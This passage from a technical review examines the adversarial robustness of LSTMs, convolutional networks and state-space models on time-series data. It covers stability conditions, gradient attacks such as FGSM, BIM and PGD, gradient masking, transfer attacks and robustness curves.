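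*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* analyzes how perturbations affect Spacetime, a forecaster with two linear recurrences. An encoder processes the past readings, and a decoder produces the forecast by feeding its own predictions back in. The analysis replaces the nonlinear parts with identity functions, so the forecast becomes a fixed matrix times the input. In this linearized model, the largest error an attacker can cause with a perturbation of L2 norm at most 1 is the matrix's largest singular value, and the corresponding singular vector is the best attack.

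The matrix contains high powers of the encoder's and decoder's own recurrence matrices. If either has a spectral radius above 1, the paper's bound on the error grows exponentially with the length of the input. If the decoder is unstable once its predictions feed back into it, the bound grows exponentially with the number of forecast steps.

The paper's experiment, with a linear predictor on a noisy sine wave, agrees only loosely with these results. The error under attack rose with the length of both the input and the forecast. But in the runs that varied the input length, the encoder's spectral radius lay between 0.87 and 0.93, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the rise with input length. The decoder with its feedback was unstable, with a spectral radius of 1.09 to 1.16. Some growth with input length is normal even in a stable recurrence. With a = 0.9, for example, the shift rises from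 0.65ε over 10 readings to 0.995ε over 50 and then levels off.

### Stable networks and short memory

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use a stricter definition that rules out temporary growth. They call a recurrent network stable if one step with the same reading x always shrinks the distance between any two states to at most λ times its previous size, for a fixed λ below 1. The simple tanh network meets this condition whenever the L2 gain of U is below 1. If a change of size ε in one reading also moves the next state by at most Lε, the geometric series from the first example limits the total shift to Lε/(1 − λ) for windows of any length.

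Stability of this kind limits memory. Miller and Hardt prove that a stable network gives almost the same output if it starts from a zero state k steps ago and ignores everything earlier. In the example with a = 0.9 and readings no larger than 1, the last 44 readings fix the final state to within 0.01. The shortened network applies one fixed function to the latest k readings at every position, so it is a feed-forward model and, in a broad sense, a nonlinear convolution. If the two networks' outputs never differ by more than ε, the effects of any perturbation on them differ by at most 2ε. For stable networks, recurrence itself therefore makes no difference to robustness. However, a convolutional network trained for the same task may learn a quite different function, so its robustness may differ.

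Miller and Hardt tested simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on two language tasks, a music task, and a task of labelling words in airline queries. None of the unconstrained networks met the definition of stability. Forcing the simple networks to meet it barely reduced their performance. The constrained LSTMs did no worse on music and only slightly worse on the queries, but their perplexity on word prediction rose from 95.7 to 113.2 (lower is better).

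Even so, the unconstrained LSTMs for language were stable on real text over long enough spans, with differences between states shrinking over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. Sensor windows are often no longer than that, so a window may end before the differences shrink. Training on short sequences also seems to make networks less stable. On music, simple networks trained on short sequences had a λ of about 3.5, compared with about 1.5 for those trained on longer ones. These measurements used sequences from the data, and an attacker may find inputs that lead to states where the network is less stable.

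### What the LSTM's gates add

Write gₜ for the new content, tanh(Wᶜxₜ + Uᶜhₜ₋₁ + bᶜ), so that the cell state follows cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ. If the gates were constants, the forget gate would do the work of a. A gate fixed at 0.95 leaves 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of a change after 60 steps. But the gates depend on the current reading and the previous hidden state, so a perturbation moves them as well. To first order,

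Δcₜ = fₜ ⊙ Δcₜ₋₁ + cₜ₋₁ ⊙ Δfₜ + gₜ ⊙ Δiₜ + iₜ ⊙ Δgₜ,

Δhₜ = oₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²cₜ) ⊙ Δcₜ + tanh(cₜ) ⊙ Δoₜ.

The first term for Δcₜ is an earlier change after decay. The second, cₜ₋₁ ⊙ Δfₜ, has no counterpart in a linear recurrence. It multiplies the change in the forget gate by the previous cell state, so the same gate change has a larger effect when the stored values are larger in magnitude. Miller and Hardt show that if no forget gate exceeds some value f below 1, each entry of the cell state stays within ±1/(1 − f), which is ±20 when f = 0.95. Without a limit on the cell state, one step of an LSTM has no finite Lipschitz constant.

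Small changes in the forget gate also compound over time, so an attacker can change how much of an earlier reading reaches the end of the window without altering the reading itself. Suppose a gate's value is normally 0.95, and a perturbation lowers the sum inside its σ function by 0.5 at every step. The gate falls to 0.92, and the share of a stored reading that survives 60 steps drops from 4.6% to 0.7%. If the perturbation raises the sum by 0.5 instead, the gate rises to 0.97 and about 15% survives.

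Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, but this doesn't guarantee robustness, because it limits the size of a change in the state and not the rate of change. For example, tanh(10c) also stays between −1 and 1, but its slope near zero is 10, so moving c from 0 to 0.05 raises the output from 0 to 0.46. Such a change can alter a classifier's prediction if it crosses a decision boundary, which may lie anywhere in the range. The limit matters more for forecasts. If the last layer is linear, its weights cap the error that any perturbation can cause, whereas the output of a ReLU network has no such cap.

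### Conditions that guarantee stability

Control engineers use LSTMs to predict the behaviour of the machines they regulate, and they have derived conditions on the weights that ensure *input-to-state stability*, meaning that bounded inputs produce a bounded state. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gives a sufficient condition that an engineer can check after training or impose during it, and *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) collects similar conditions for LSTMs and GRUs. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) derives a version in the L∞ norm, which most attack budgets use. However, like the bound on the hidden state, this property limits how large the state becomes but not how far a small perturbation moves it.

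The relevant property is incremental input-to-state stability, which bounds the distance between the network's states in two runs by two terms. One depends on the initial difference between the states and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest difference between the inputs. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) shows that a multi-layer LSTM has this property if each layer satisfies a known condition on its weights.

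Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, loosen that condition. It requires a 2-by-2 matrix, calculated from the weights of each layer, to have a spectral radius below 1. Part of the matrix is the quantity

α = ¼‖Uᶠ‖c̄ + ī‖Uᶜ‖ + ¼‖Uⁱ‖ḡ,

where c̄, ī and ḡ are upper limits on the cell state, the input gate and the new content. The three terms match the three extra terms in Δcₜ above, and the factor ¼ is the steepest slope of σ. A full cell, a large c̄, makes the condition harder to meet.

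Such conditions are hard to combine with long memory. Miller and Hardt's condition for LSTMs requires the absolute values of the recurrent weights into each forget gate to sum to less than (1 − f)², where f is the largest value the forget gates can reach. If f is 0.95, the limit is 0.0025. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls the comparable conditions for GRUs conservative because they rely on worst-case norms, so a network that fails them may still be stable.

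An experiment by Yoshihara and colleagues shows how wide this margin can be. They trained small LSTMs to predict the water levels in two connected tanks from the previous levels and the control signal. They added a false pulse to both level readings for about ten steps and counted the steps until the output returned to normal. The ordinary LSTM had a spectral radius of about 1.5 × 10¹¹, yet it recovered in about 21 steps from a pulse of size 1, on a scale where levels ranged from 0 to 10.

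| LSTM | Average error without a pulse | Recovery time, pulse of 1 | Largest change in output, pulse of 1 | Largest change in output, pulse of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.007 | 21.3 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| Trained to meet the stability condition | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 2.80 |
| Trained with random pulses of up to 10 | 0.012 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 5.88 |

The LSTM that met the condition recovered about 25 times faster, but the small pulse disturbed its output seven times as much. This is likely because a network with a short memory relies heavily on the latest reading, so a false reading strongly affects its prediction. The ordinary network could weigh the false reading against a longer history, but took longer to recover. Recovery time matters most for a system that carries its state from one window to the next, while the size of the disturbance matters more for an attack on a single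 window. The guarantee of stability did not reduce that size. The pulses were simple offsets, so an optimised attack would probably have done more harm to all three networks.

### Do gates filter out adversarial changes?

One argument for the LSTM is that its gates learn to suppress noise, so they should also suppress a small adversarial change. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which compares models that detect attacks in network traffic.

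A recurrent network's resistance to random noise is also a poor guide to its worst-case behavior. In the one-number recurrence with a = 0.9, random changes of ±ε typically shift the final state by 0.23ε, while an attacker's changes shift it by 0.995ε. Gates give an attacker another target because they are learned functions of the readings, so a white-box attacker can calculate which change will open an input gate or close a forget gate.

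The results of Raj and colleagues do not support the argument either. Their LSTM was less robust than their convolutional network, which kept 95.5% accuracy at ε = 0.01 on standardised features. The experiment could not have revealed any filtering over time, because the LSTM received each traffic record as a single time step and the forget gate had no earlier memory to act on. The convolutional side of the comparison is also doubtful, because the paper's model settings list six fully connected layers for that network.

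The hypothesis still has some merit, because a gate that is almost fully open or closed is hard to move with a small perturbation. The slope of σ is 0.25 when the gate's value is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when the value is 0.02 or 0.98. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) shows that training can exploit this kind of mechanism. Its LSTM was trained to detect whether the first and last words of a three-to-ten-word sequence matched, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other. After training against worst-case bounds on the attack, the network was provably correct on all 1,000 test sequences.

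That task was unusually favourable because the attacker could not change the two words that mattered, so the network only had to learn to ignore fixed positions. An attacker with an L∞ budget on a sensor window can change the informative readings as well as the rest. The result also depended on special training, so it gives no reason to expect the same filtering from a normally trained LSTM.

State-space models can be used to examine more closely whether input-dependent memory helps. Mamba, a newer relative of S4, calculates some of its recurrence parameters from the current input, as an LSTM does with its gates. Qi and colleagues prove that models with fixed parameters have a bounded output error under attack, and warn that the error of input-dependent models may explode. They also trained both kinds on images presented as long pixel sequences, and attacked them with ten-step PGD and with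 AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training.

| Data | Model | Before attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | S4 (fixed) | 99.16% | 4.57% | 0.07% |
| MNIST | Mamba (input-dependent) | 98.93% | 25.53% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | S4 (fixed) | 78.78% | 10.38% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mamba (input-dependent) | 72.59% | 5.76% | 0.43% |

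On MNIST, Mamba, whose memory depends on the input, had an advantage under PGD but none under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it was the weaker model under both attacks. These accuracies are too close to zero to show which design is more fragile, but adjusting the memory to the input did not filter out a strong attack.

Decay that does not depend on the input may be more useful. *Understanding the Functional Roles of Modelling Components in Spiking Neural Networks* (Yin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose units accumulate input and emit a pulse once the total passes a threshold. A leak, similar to a forget gate but with a fixed value, reduces the total at each step. On handwritten digits recorded by an event camera, randomly deleting events lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The drop was about 18 points without the leak and about 13 with added recurrent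 connections. Deliberate attacks also needed larger perturbations when the leak was stronger. These networks differ from LSTMs in many ways, but the pattern agrees with the simple recurrence, where less of the perturbation accumulated when decay was faster.

For an LSTM on sensor data, one could separate the effect of decay from the effect of changes to the gates by running the same attack twice, once normally and once with every gate frozen at its value on the clean window. The frozen network still has the decay, but the attacker can't change its gates. If it proved much harder to fool, the gates would be making the LSTM more vulnerable rather than filtering out the perturbation.

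## Finding the worst perturbation and checking that the attack works

For a linear model, an attacker can compute the worst perturbation directly from the weights. For a trained network with ReLUs or gates, the attacker has to search for it, and if the search fails, the network looks more robust than it is. When an experiment attacks an LSTM and a convolutional network, the results therefore depend partly on how well the search works on each.

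### One step or many

The common attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss J rises when reading i rises and everything else stays fixed. For a small perturbation δ,

J(X + δ) ≈ J(X) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker maximises this sum as for a single filter, with the gradients in place of the weights. This is FGSM:

X′ = X + ε · sign(g).

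Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂, so each reading changes in proportion to its gradient. If three readings have gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.01 and the budget is 0.1, FGSM changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, while the L2 attack changes them by about 0.097, −0.024 and 0.0005.

BIM recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps of size α:

X₀ = X, Xₘ₊₁ = clip(Xₘ + α · sign(∇J(Xₘ))).

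If a reading has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation resets it to the nearest allowed value. PGD usually differs only in its starting point, which it picks at random within the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the two attacks nearly identical and advises against counting them as separate tests. The L2 version of PGD steps along the gradient itself and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer.

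FGSM relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the original window, so it can fail when ε is large. On the engine-noise dataset FordA, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that FGSM stopped fooling their ResNet at larger budgets, while BIM drove its accuracy almost to zero. Mode and Hoque saw a similar gap on their turbofan GRU, where at ε = 1.2 the root-mean-square error reached 53.67 under BIM but only 32.63 under FGSM. Both groups attribute this to FGSM adding the full ε to every reading in a single step. BIM can also end up moving every reading by ε, so the more basic reason is that it recomputes the gradient after each step.

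Mode and Hoque set the step size α to ε/I, where I is the number of steps, as did Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*. Clipping then has no effect, and a reading changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If the sign is reversed in a quarter of the steps, the reading ends only ε/2 from where it began. This helps explain why BIM's altered series look closer to the originals than FGSM's. The attack may therefore change readings by much less than ε allows, so a worst-case test should take larger steps and use clipping to enforce the limit.

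If a forecasting model's loss is the squared error (f(X) − y)², its gradient is 2(f(X) − y)∇f(X), so the attack pushes the forecast further in the direction it is already wrong. An attacker who doesn't know the true value y cannot substitute the model's own forecast, because the gradient would then be zero. The substitution does work in classification, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked their test series without using the true labels.

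### How the gradient reaches each reading

In a convolutional layer, each reading contributes to k outputs of a filter, and its gradient collects a contribution from each of them. Let uₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's output at time t, set to zero where the ReLU is off. Then

∂J/∂xₛ = Σⱼ wⱼ uₛ₋ⱼ, with j running from 0 to k − 1.

Calculating the gradient with respect to a convolutional layer's input is another convolution, with the same weights in reverse order. A layer with many filters adds up their contributions, and the calculation repeats for each layer below. Every reading in the window is the same number of layers from the model's answer. With global average pooling, the gradient also starts equally strong at every position. Readings near the edges contribute to fewer outputs, but otherwise a reading's position does not systematically weaken its gradient.

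In a recurrent network that answers from its final state, the first reading is separated from the answer by as many steps as the window has readings. Backpropagation through time starts from the gradient at the final state, qₙ = ∂J/∂hₙ, and carries it backwards:

qₜ₋₁ = Jₜᵀqₜ, ∂J/∂xₜ = Bₜᵀqₜ.

The matrices Jₜ and Bₜ from the previous section describe how the state depends on the previous state and on the current reading. In an LSTM, the state includes h and c. The gradient's most direct path back is along the cell state, where each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate. Other paths run through the gates themselves.

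Vanishing gradients need not weaken an FGSM or L2 attack, as the one-number recurrence with a = 0.9 shows for a window of 80 readings. The gradient for the first reading is 0.9⁷⁹, or about 0.00024, times that for the last. This small gradient is correct, since the first reading hardly affects the answer. FGSM still changes that reading by the full ε, because it uses only the gradient's sign. The first 40 readings produce only 1.5% of the shift in the final state, so an attacker who got all 40 signs wrong would lose just 3% of the effect. An L2 attack puts 88% of its squared length into the last ten readings, which affect the final state most.

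### When gradients are zero or point the wrong way

An attack can fail when a gradient rounds to exactly zero or when its sign gives the wrong direction for a change of size ε. Single-precision arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so a gradient that halves at each step back in time rounds to zero after about 150 steps, and one that shrinks by a tenth at each step does so after nearly 1,000. FGSM leaves a reading unchanged if its gradient is exactly zero, so counting the unchanged readings is a simple way to detect zero gradients.

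The loss function can make the gradient zero for the whole window. Consider a two-class network with a single output σ(z), where the correct answer is 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is σ(z) − 1. Once z passes about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds σ(z) to exactly 1, and every reading's gradient becomes zero. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, so a very confident network can look immune whether or not it is.

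*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers for voting, found zero gradients in two trained convolutional networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. On a third network, the success rate of an automatic version of PGD did not rise steadily as ε grew. The remedy was a modified loss based on the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, since these scores still change when the probabilities have stopped changing.

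A convolutional network can also stop an attack even when no number is too small to store. In the previous example, the filter (0.5, −1, 0.5) is followed by a ReLU and a global average, and on a flat series the filter outputs exactly zero everywhere. Standard software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to zero, so the gradient is zero and FGSM and BIM never move, although an alternating perturbation would raise the average to ε. PGD's random start makes some filter outputs positive, which gives the attack a nonzero gradient.

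Gates can make the gradient point away from the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss depends on one reading x through −0.1x + σ(40(x − 0.2)), where the first term is a weak direct effect and the second is a gate that is almost closed at x = 0. The gradient at x = 0 is negative, so FGSM lowers the reading. With ε = 0.3, this raises the loss by only 0.03, whereas increasing the reading by 0.3 would open the gate and raise the loss by 0.95. BIM also follows the gradient down. PGD finds the larger increase whenever it starts above about 0.05, which happens in 42% of random starts, so ten starts would almost always be enough in this one-reading example.

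Researchers call such failures gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One cause was vanishing or exploding gradients in defences that ran a network repeatedly and fed each output into the next run. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) also lists reliance on vanishing gradients among the factors that complicate an evaluation. An LSTM has the same repeated structure, so an attack on one needs checking even if the model is undefended.

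### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, the first five in the table. The last comes from the checklist of Carlini and colleagues.

| Test | Sign that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| Compare one-step and iterated attacks at the same ε | The one-step attack does more damage |
| Compare white-box attacks with transferred or gradient-free ones | An attack without the model's gradients does more damage |
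| Make ε very large | Success stays below 100% |
| Try 100,000 or more random perturbations per window | Random search succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
| Increase ε | Success does not rise |
| Double the number of steps | Success still rises |

With a large enough budget ε, the attack's success rate must reach 100%, because the attacker can replace any window with one from another class. If all readings lie between −1 and 1, ε = 2 is enough. For forecasts, the error should keep growing with ε until the output reaches the limit of its range.

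Damage should never fall as ε grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use a smaller change. Damage from FGSM can still fall because FGSM always uses the full ε. This happened on FordA, where BIM's success shows that the gradients were still useful.

Gradient-free attacks try changes to the input and observe how the model's output responds, instead of using the model's own gradients. An attacker can estimate the gradient numerically by moving each reading up and down in turn, which takes 2,240 trials per step for the 1,120 readings in the turbofan window. Attacks that need only the predicted label take more trials but still work when the probabilities have rounded to 0 or 1. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack of each kind and warn against relying on FGSM alone. They also advise comparing attacks on each input separately, because averages can hide inputs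 on which only the weaker attack succeeds. A window should count as robust only if every attack on it fails.

Passing these tests does not prove that an attack works. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of masking and are not a conclusive test.

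More recent work has moved towards standard sets of attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that measured robustness is very sensitive to attack settings, and describes AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, as more reliable. In the comparison of Mamba and S4 on handwritten digits, for example, Mamba's advantage under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

The attack software can also introduce errors. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that use mismatched models, unverified code or unequal amounts of computation. Their AttackBench framework ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens for masking with three signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box success, and finds that combining them works better than using any one alone. It also reports that testing with a single norm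 can hide a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

Attacks with the same number of steps and the same step size are not necessarily equally strong against an LSTM and a convolutional network. It is fairer to keep adding steps and random starts for each model until the damage stops increasing. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps for this reason.

### Transfer between recurrent and convolutional models

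A transfer attack is a useful check because it does not need the target's gradients. It can also show whether two designs share weaknesses. Mode and Hoque computed perturbations on each of their turbofan models at ε = 0.3 and applied them to the other two. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the remaining-life estimates under FGSM and then BIM.

| Perturbation computed on | Applied to CNN (7.92 before attack) | Applied to LSTM (5.83) | Applied to GRU (5.77) |
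|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 17.76 / 28.45 | 12.23 / 24.12 |
| LSTM | 18.23 / 31.13 | – | 11.33 / 18.65 |
| GRU | 16.22 / 30.45 | 10.89 / 19.52 | – |

All of these errors are below those from white-box attacks on the same targets, which for the GRU were about 17.0 and 31.5, so the turbofan results pass this check for masking. It is harder to tell whether they show shared weaknesses, because the convolutional and recurrent networks used windows of different lengths and the paper does not explain how it adapted perturbations from one length to the other. The paper also has no control with random changes of ±0.3, so it is unclear how much of the damage any perturbation of that size would have caused.

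The window lengths do match in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020), which used 14 hourly readings to forecast household power use and 60 days of data to forecast Google's share price. The table shows how much transferred perturbations raised the root-mean-square error at ε = 0.2, again under FGSM and then BIM.

| Computed on | Applied to | Household power | Share price |
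|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 10.2% / 18.7% | 16.9% / 24.1% |
| CNN | GRU | 10.8% / 18.1% | 16.2% / 23.4% |
| LSTM | CNN | 8.3% / 16.9% | 13.1% / 18.6% |
| LSTM | GRU | 7.5% / 11.2% | 11.1% / 16.4% |
| GRU | CNN | 9.2% / 16.5% | 13.8% / 19.7% |
| GRU | LSTM | 6.6% / 11.7% | 11.6% / 16.3% |

On the share-price data, white-box FGSM fails the check on both recurrent networks. It raised the LSTM's error by 12.9% and the GRU's by 13.1%, while perturbations computed on the convolutional network raised them by 16.9% and 16.2%. More harmful perturbations therefore existed within the budget, and white-box FGSM did not find them. Gradient masking is not the only possible cause, since a single step can also miss them when the loss is curved, and white-box BIM did beat every transferred attack. But the FGSM results can't show that the recurrent networks were more robust, because white-box FGSM raised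 the convolutional network's error by 16%, slightly less than the transferred perturbations raised the error of either recurrent network.

Experiments on classifiers give further evidence that attacks transfer from convolutional to recurrent models. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, computed attacks on a 1D-CNN and applied them to an LSTM and a GRU without querying either model. The attacks were targeted, so an attack counted as successful only if the model chose a particular wrong class.

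| Dataset | Classes | Success on LSTM | Success on GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder-Bell-Funnel (simulated) | 3 | 89% | 87% |
| Synthetic Control (simulated) | 6 | 80% | 71% |
| Cricket X, Y and Z | 12 | 57–58% | 53–56% |
| WISDM (human activity) | 6 | 50% | 41% |
| Chlorine Concentration | 3 | 39% | 49% |
| HAPT (human activity) | 12 | 37% | 43% |
| Character Trajectories | 20 | 5.7% | 5.5% |

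When any wrong class counted, the success rate rose to about 80% on most datasets. These rates are not comparable with results for an L∞ budget, because the attack limited changes in statistics such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each series. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this keeps an altered series closer to its true class than an L∞ or L2 limit does. But the statistics they used do not depend on the order of the readings, so shuffling a series would leave them unchanged. Some altered series may have come to resemble the target class, in which case a model that changed its prediction was not making a mistake. This could help explain why success was highest on two simulated datasets that were among the hardest to attack under the L∞ budget of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues.

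In the study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, perturbations transferred between the two convolutional networks caused a fall in accuracy 88% as large as the white-box fall for FGSM and 75% as large for BIM. BIM still reduced accuracy more in absolute terms.

### What transfer implies about shared features

If two models respond to the same patterns, their gradients should often have the same sign. Let p be the share of model B's total absolute gradient that lies on readings where model A's gradient has the same sign. To first order, an FGSM perturbation computed on A raises B's loss 2p − 1 times as much as one computed on B. If the signs match only by chance, p averages 0.5 and the average effect is zero. For the effect to be 80% as large, p must be 0.9. This is only a rough guide for forecasts, because if A's forecast is too high and B's is too low, an attack that pushes A's higher may at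 first improve B's.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain transfer by "non-robust" features, patterns that help a model predict but that small perturbations can alter. Models trained on similar data would learn many of the same features, whatever their design. The wearable-sensor experiments had no recurrent network, but they did vary the training data while keeping the design fixed, and the shared architecture was not enough for strong transfer. With 1D-CNNs trained on two different activity datasets, BIM at ε = 0.1 fooled the source model on 86.91% of windows and the target model on 0.19%. At ε = 0.9, on data scaled from −1 to 1, the rates were 97.94% and 25.78%.

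Perturbations also transferred well from wrist to chest sensors, with success rates above 90% in some cases, but from chest to ankle the rate was at most about 40%. These rates may be misleading because the ankle model classified only 19% of unaltered chest windows correctly, and the paper does not make clear how its success score treats windows that were misclassified before any attack.

Transfer also depends on the type of attack. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained a fully connected network on 45 summary statistics of each window and applied its perturbations to five other kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest neighbours. On one dataset, BIM at ε = 0.5 succeeded on 84–90% of the inputs. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the source model, succeeded on 100% of inputs against that model but only 7–44% against the other classifiers. Such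 a change barely crosses the source model's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further away. Poor transfer of minimal perturbations is therefore weak evidence that two models use different features.

Transfer is not always evidence of a flaw, either. If a rising temperature really indicates engine wear, a perturbation that lowers the temperature readings should make any accurate model predict a longer life. Two models may respond similarly because both have learned this relationship.

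The two studies by Mode and Hoque allow a comparison across designs. For each transferred BIM attack, the next table shows the increase in error divided by the increase from white-box BIM on the same target.

| Computed on → applied to | Turbofan | Household power | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → LSTM | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| CNN → GRU | 71% | 83% | 81% |
| LSTM → CNN | 74% | 65% | 53% |
| GRU → CNN | 72% | 64% | 56% |
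| LSTM → GRU | 50% | 52% | 57% |
| GRU → LSTM | 52% | 51% | 60% |

On all three datasets, perturbations computed on the convolutional network harmed each recurrent network more than those computed on the other recurrent network did. This is evidence against a distinctive weakness shared by recurrent networks, which should make perturbations transfer especially well between the LSTM and the GRU. Transfer was substantial in every direction, which suggests that the models share features that come from the data rather than from recurrence or convolution.

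The convolutional source may have an advantage because recurrent networks give early readings tiny gradients whose signs may change from step to step. With α = ε/I, each change leaves part of the budget unused. The advantage may also be specific to the networks tested, since each dataset had only one reported model of each type. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute model as similar to the target as possible, but for these recurrent networks a convolutional substitute gave the stronger test.

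## Measuring robustness across a range of perturbation sizes

The model that is more accurate under attack at one perturbation size ε can be less accurate at a larger one. Many experiments still report accuracy at only one ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that twelve gave results for only one perturbation size.

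### The robustness curve

For a classifier f, the robustness curve gives the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the model wrong:

R(ε) = P(f(X + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

The robust error R(ε) equals the clean error at ε = 0 and cannot decrease as ε grows. Papers on sensor data usually plot robust accuracy, 1 − R(ε), instead.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed these curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* and also defined a margin curve, which counts every window whose predicted class the attacker can change, even if the model had already misclassified it. The margin curve therefore starts at zero for every model. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* also ignores whether the original prediction was correct, defining robust accuracy as the share of test windows on which the attack fails to change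 the prediction. By that definition, the CERN classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 0 would be 1, while its clean accuracy is 0.939, so the two figures should not be plotted on the same curve.

Robust accuracy can be measured at every ε without running a separate attack for each one. Let rᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify window i, with rᵢ = 0 if the model already gets the window wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of windows with rᵢ > ε. An attack can overestimate rᵢ by missing a smaller perturbation that also works, but it cannot underestimate rᵢ, so the measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one. An experiment that runs several attacks at several budgets should keep the smallest successful perturbation for each window. The resulting curve is the lowest that those attacks can support, and it cannot rise with ε, whereas a curve from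 FGSM alone sometimes does.

### Crossing curves

Take two models with these invented accuracies under attack:

| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A common summary is the area under the curve. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, and dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average accuracy:

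average = Σₖ ½(aₖ + aₖ₊₁)(εₖ₊₁ − εₖ) / (ε_max − ε_min),

where aₖ is the accuracy at the k-th budget. Another summary is the ε at which accuracy falls to a set level, which the same straight lines provide.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, ε from 0 to 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.80 | A |
| Average accuracy, ε from 0 to 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | B |
| ε at which accuracy falls to 80% | 0.030 | 0.025 | A |
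| ε at which accuracy falls to 50% | 0.070 | 0.091 | B |
| Average from 0 to 0.05, divided by clean accuracy | 0.87 | 0.91 | B |

The curves cross at about ε = 0.039, so someone who prefers either model can choose a range or accuracy level that favors it. The crossing point is uncertain because the straight lines between measurements are a guess. The three measurements show only that accuracy falls from one to the next. A's average from 0 to 0.05 could be between 0.70 and 0.95, and B's between 0.72 and 0.88. Finding out which is higher would require testing more budgets within that range.

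The last row of the table depends on how robustness is defined. Dividing by clean accuracy measures how much of its own accuracy a model keeps, which favours B even over the short range. It can also overrate a useless model, since one that gives every window the same label keeps 100% of its accuracy. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the trapezoidal average in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark for agents that control simulated robots from camera images. They call it "clean-normalized", but their formula divides by the same constant for every agent, so an agent with a better clean score keeps that advantage.

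The area under the accuracy curve from 0 to ε_max equals the mean of the windows' minimal perturbations rᵢ, with any value above ε_max counted as ε_max. Extending the range therefore gives more weight to the windows that are hardest to attack. The mean is 0.064 for A and 0.069 for B.

The error curves of real models also cross. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks of the same design. At an L∞ budget of 1/255, adversarial training had the lowest error of the four, 0.38, against 0.43 for a method that trains on a provable bound. At 8/255, adversarial training had the highest error, 0.92, against 0.73 for the provable-bound method. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget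 on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

The network-traffic experiment of Raj and colleagues contains a weaker crossing between a convolutional network and an LSTM.

| Attack | ε | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% |

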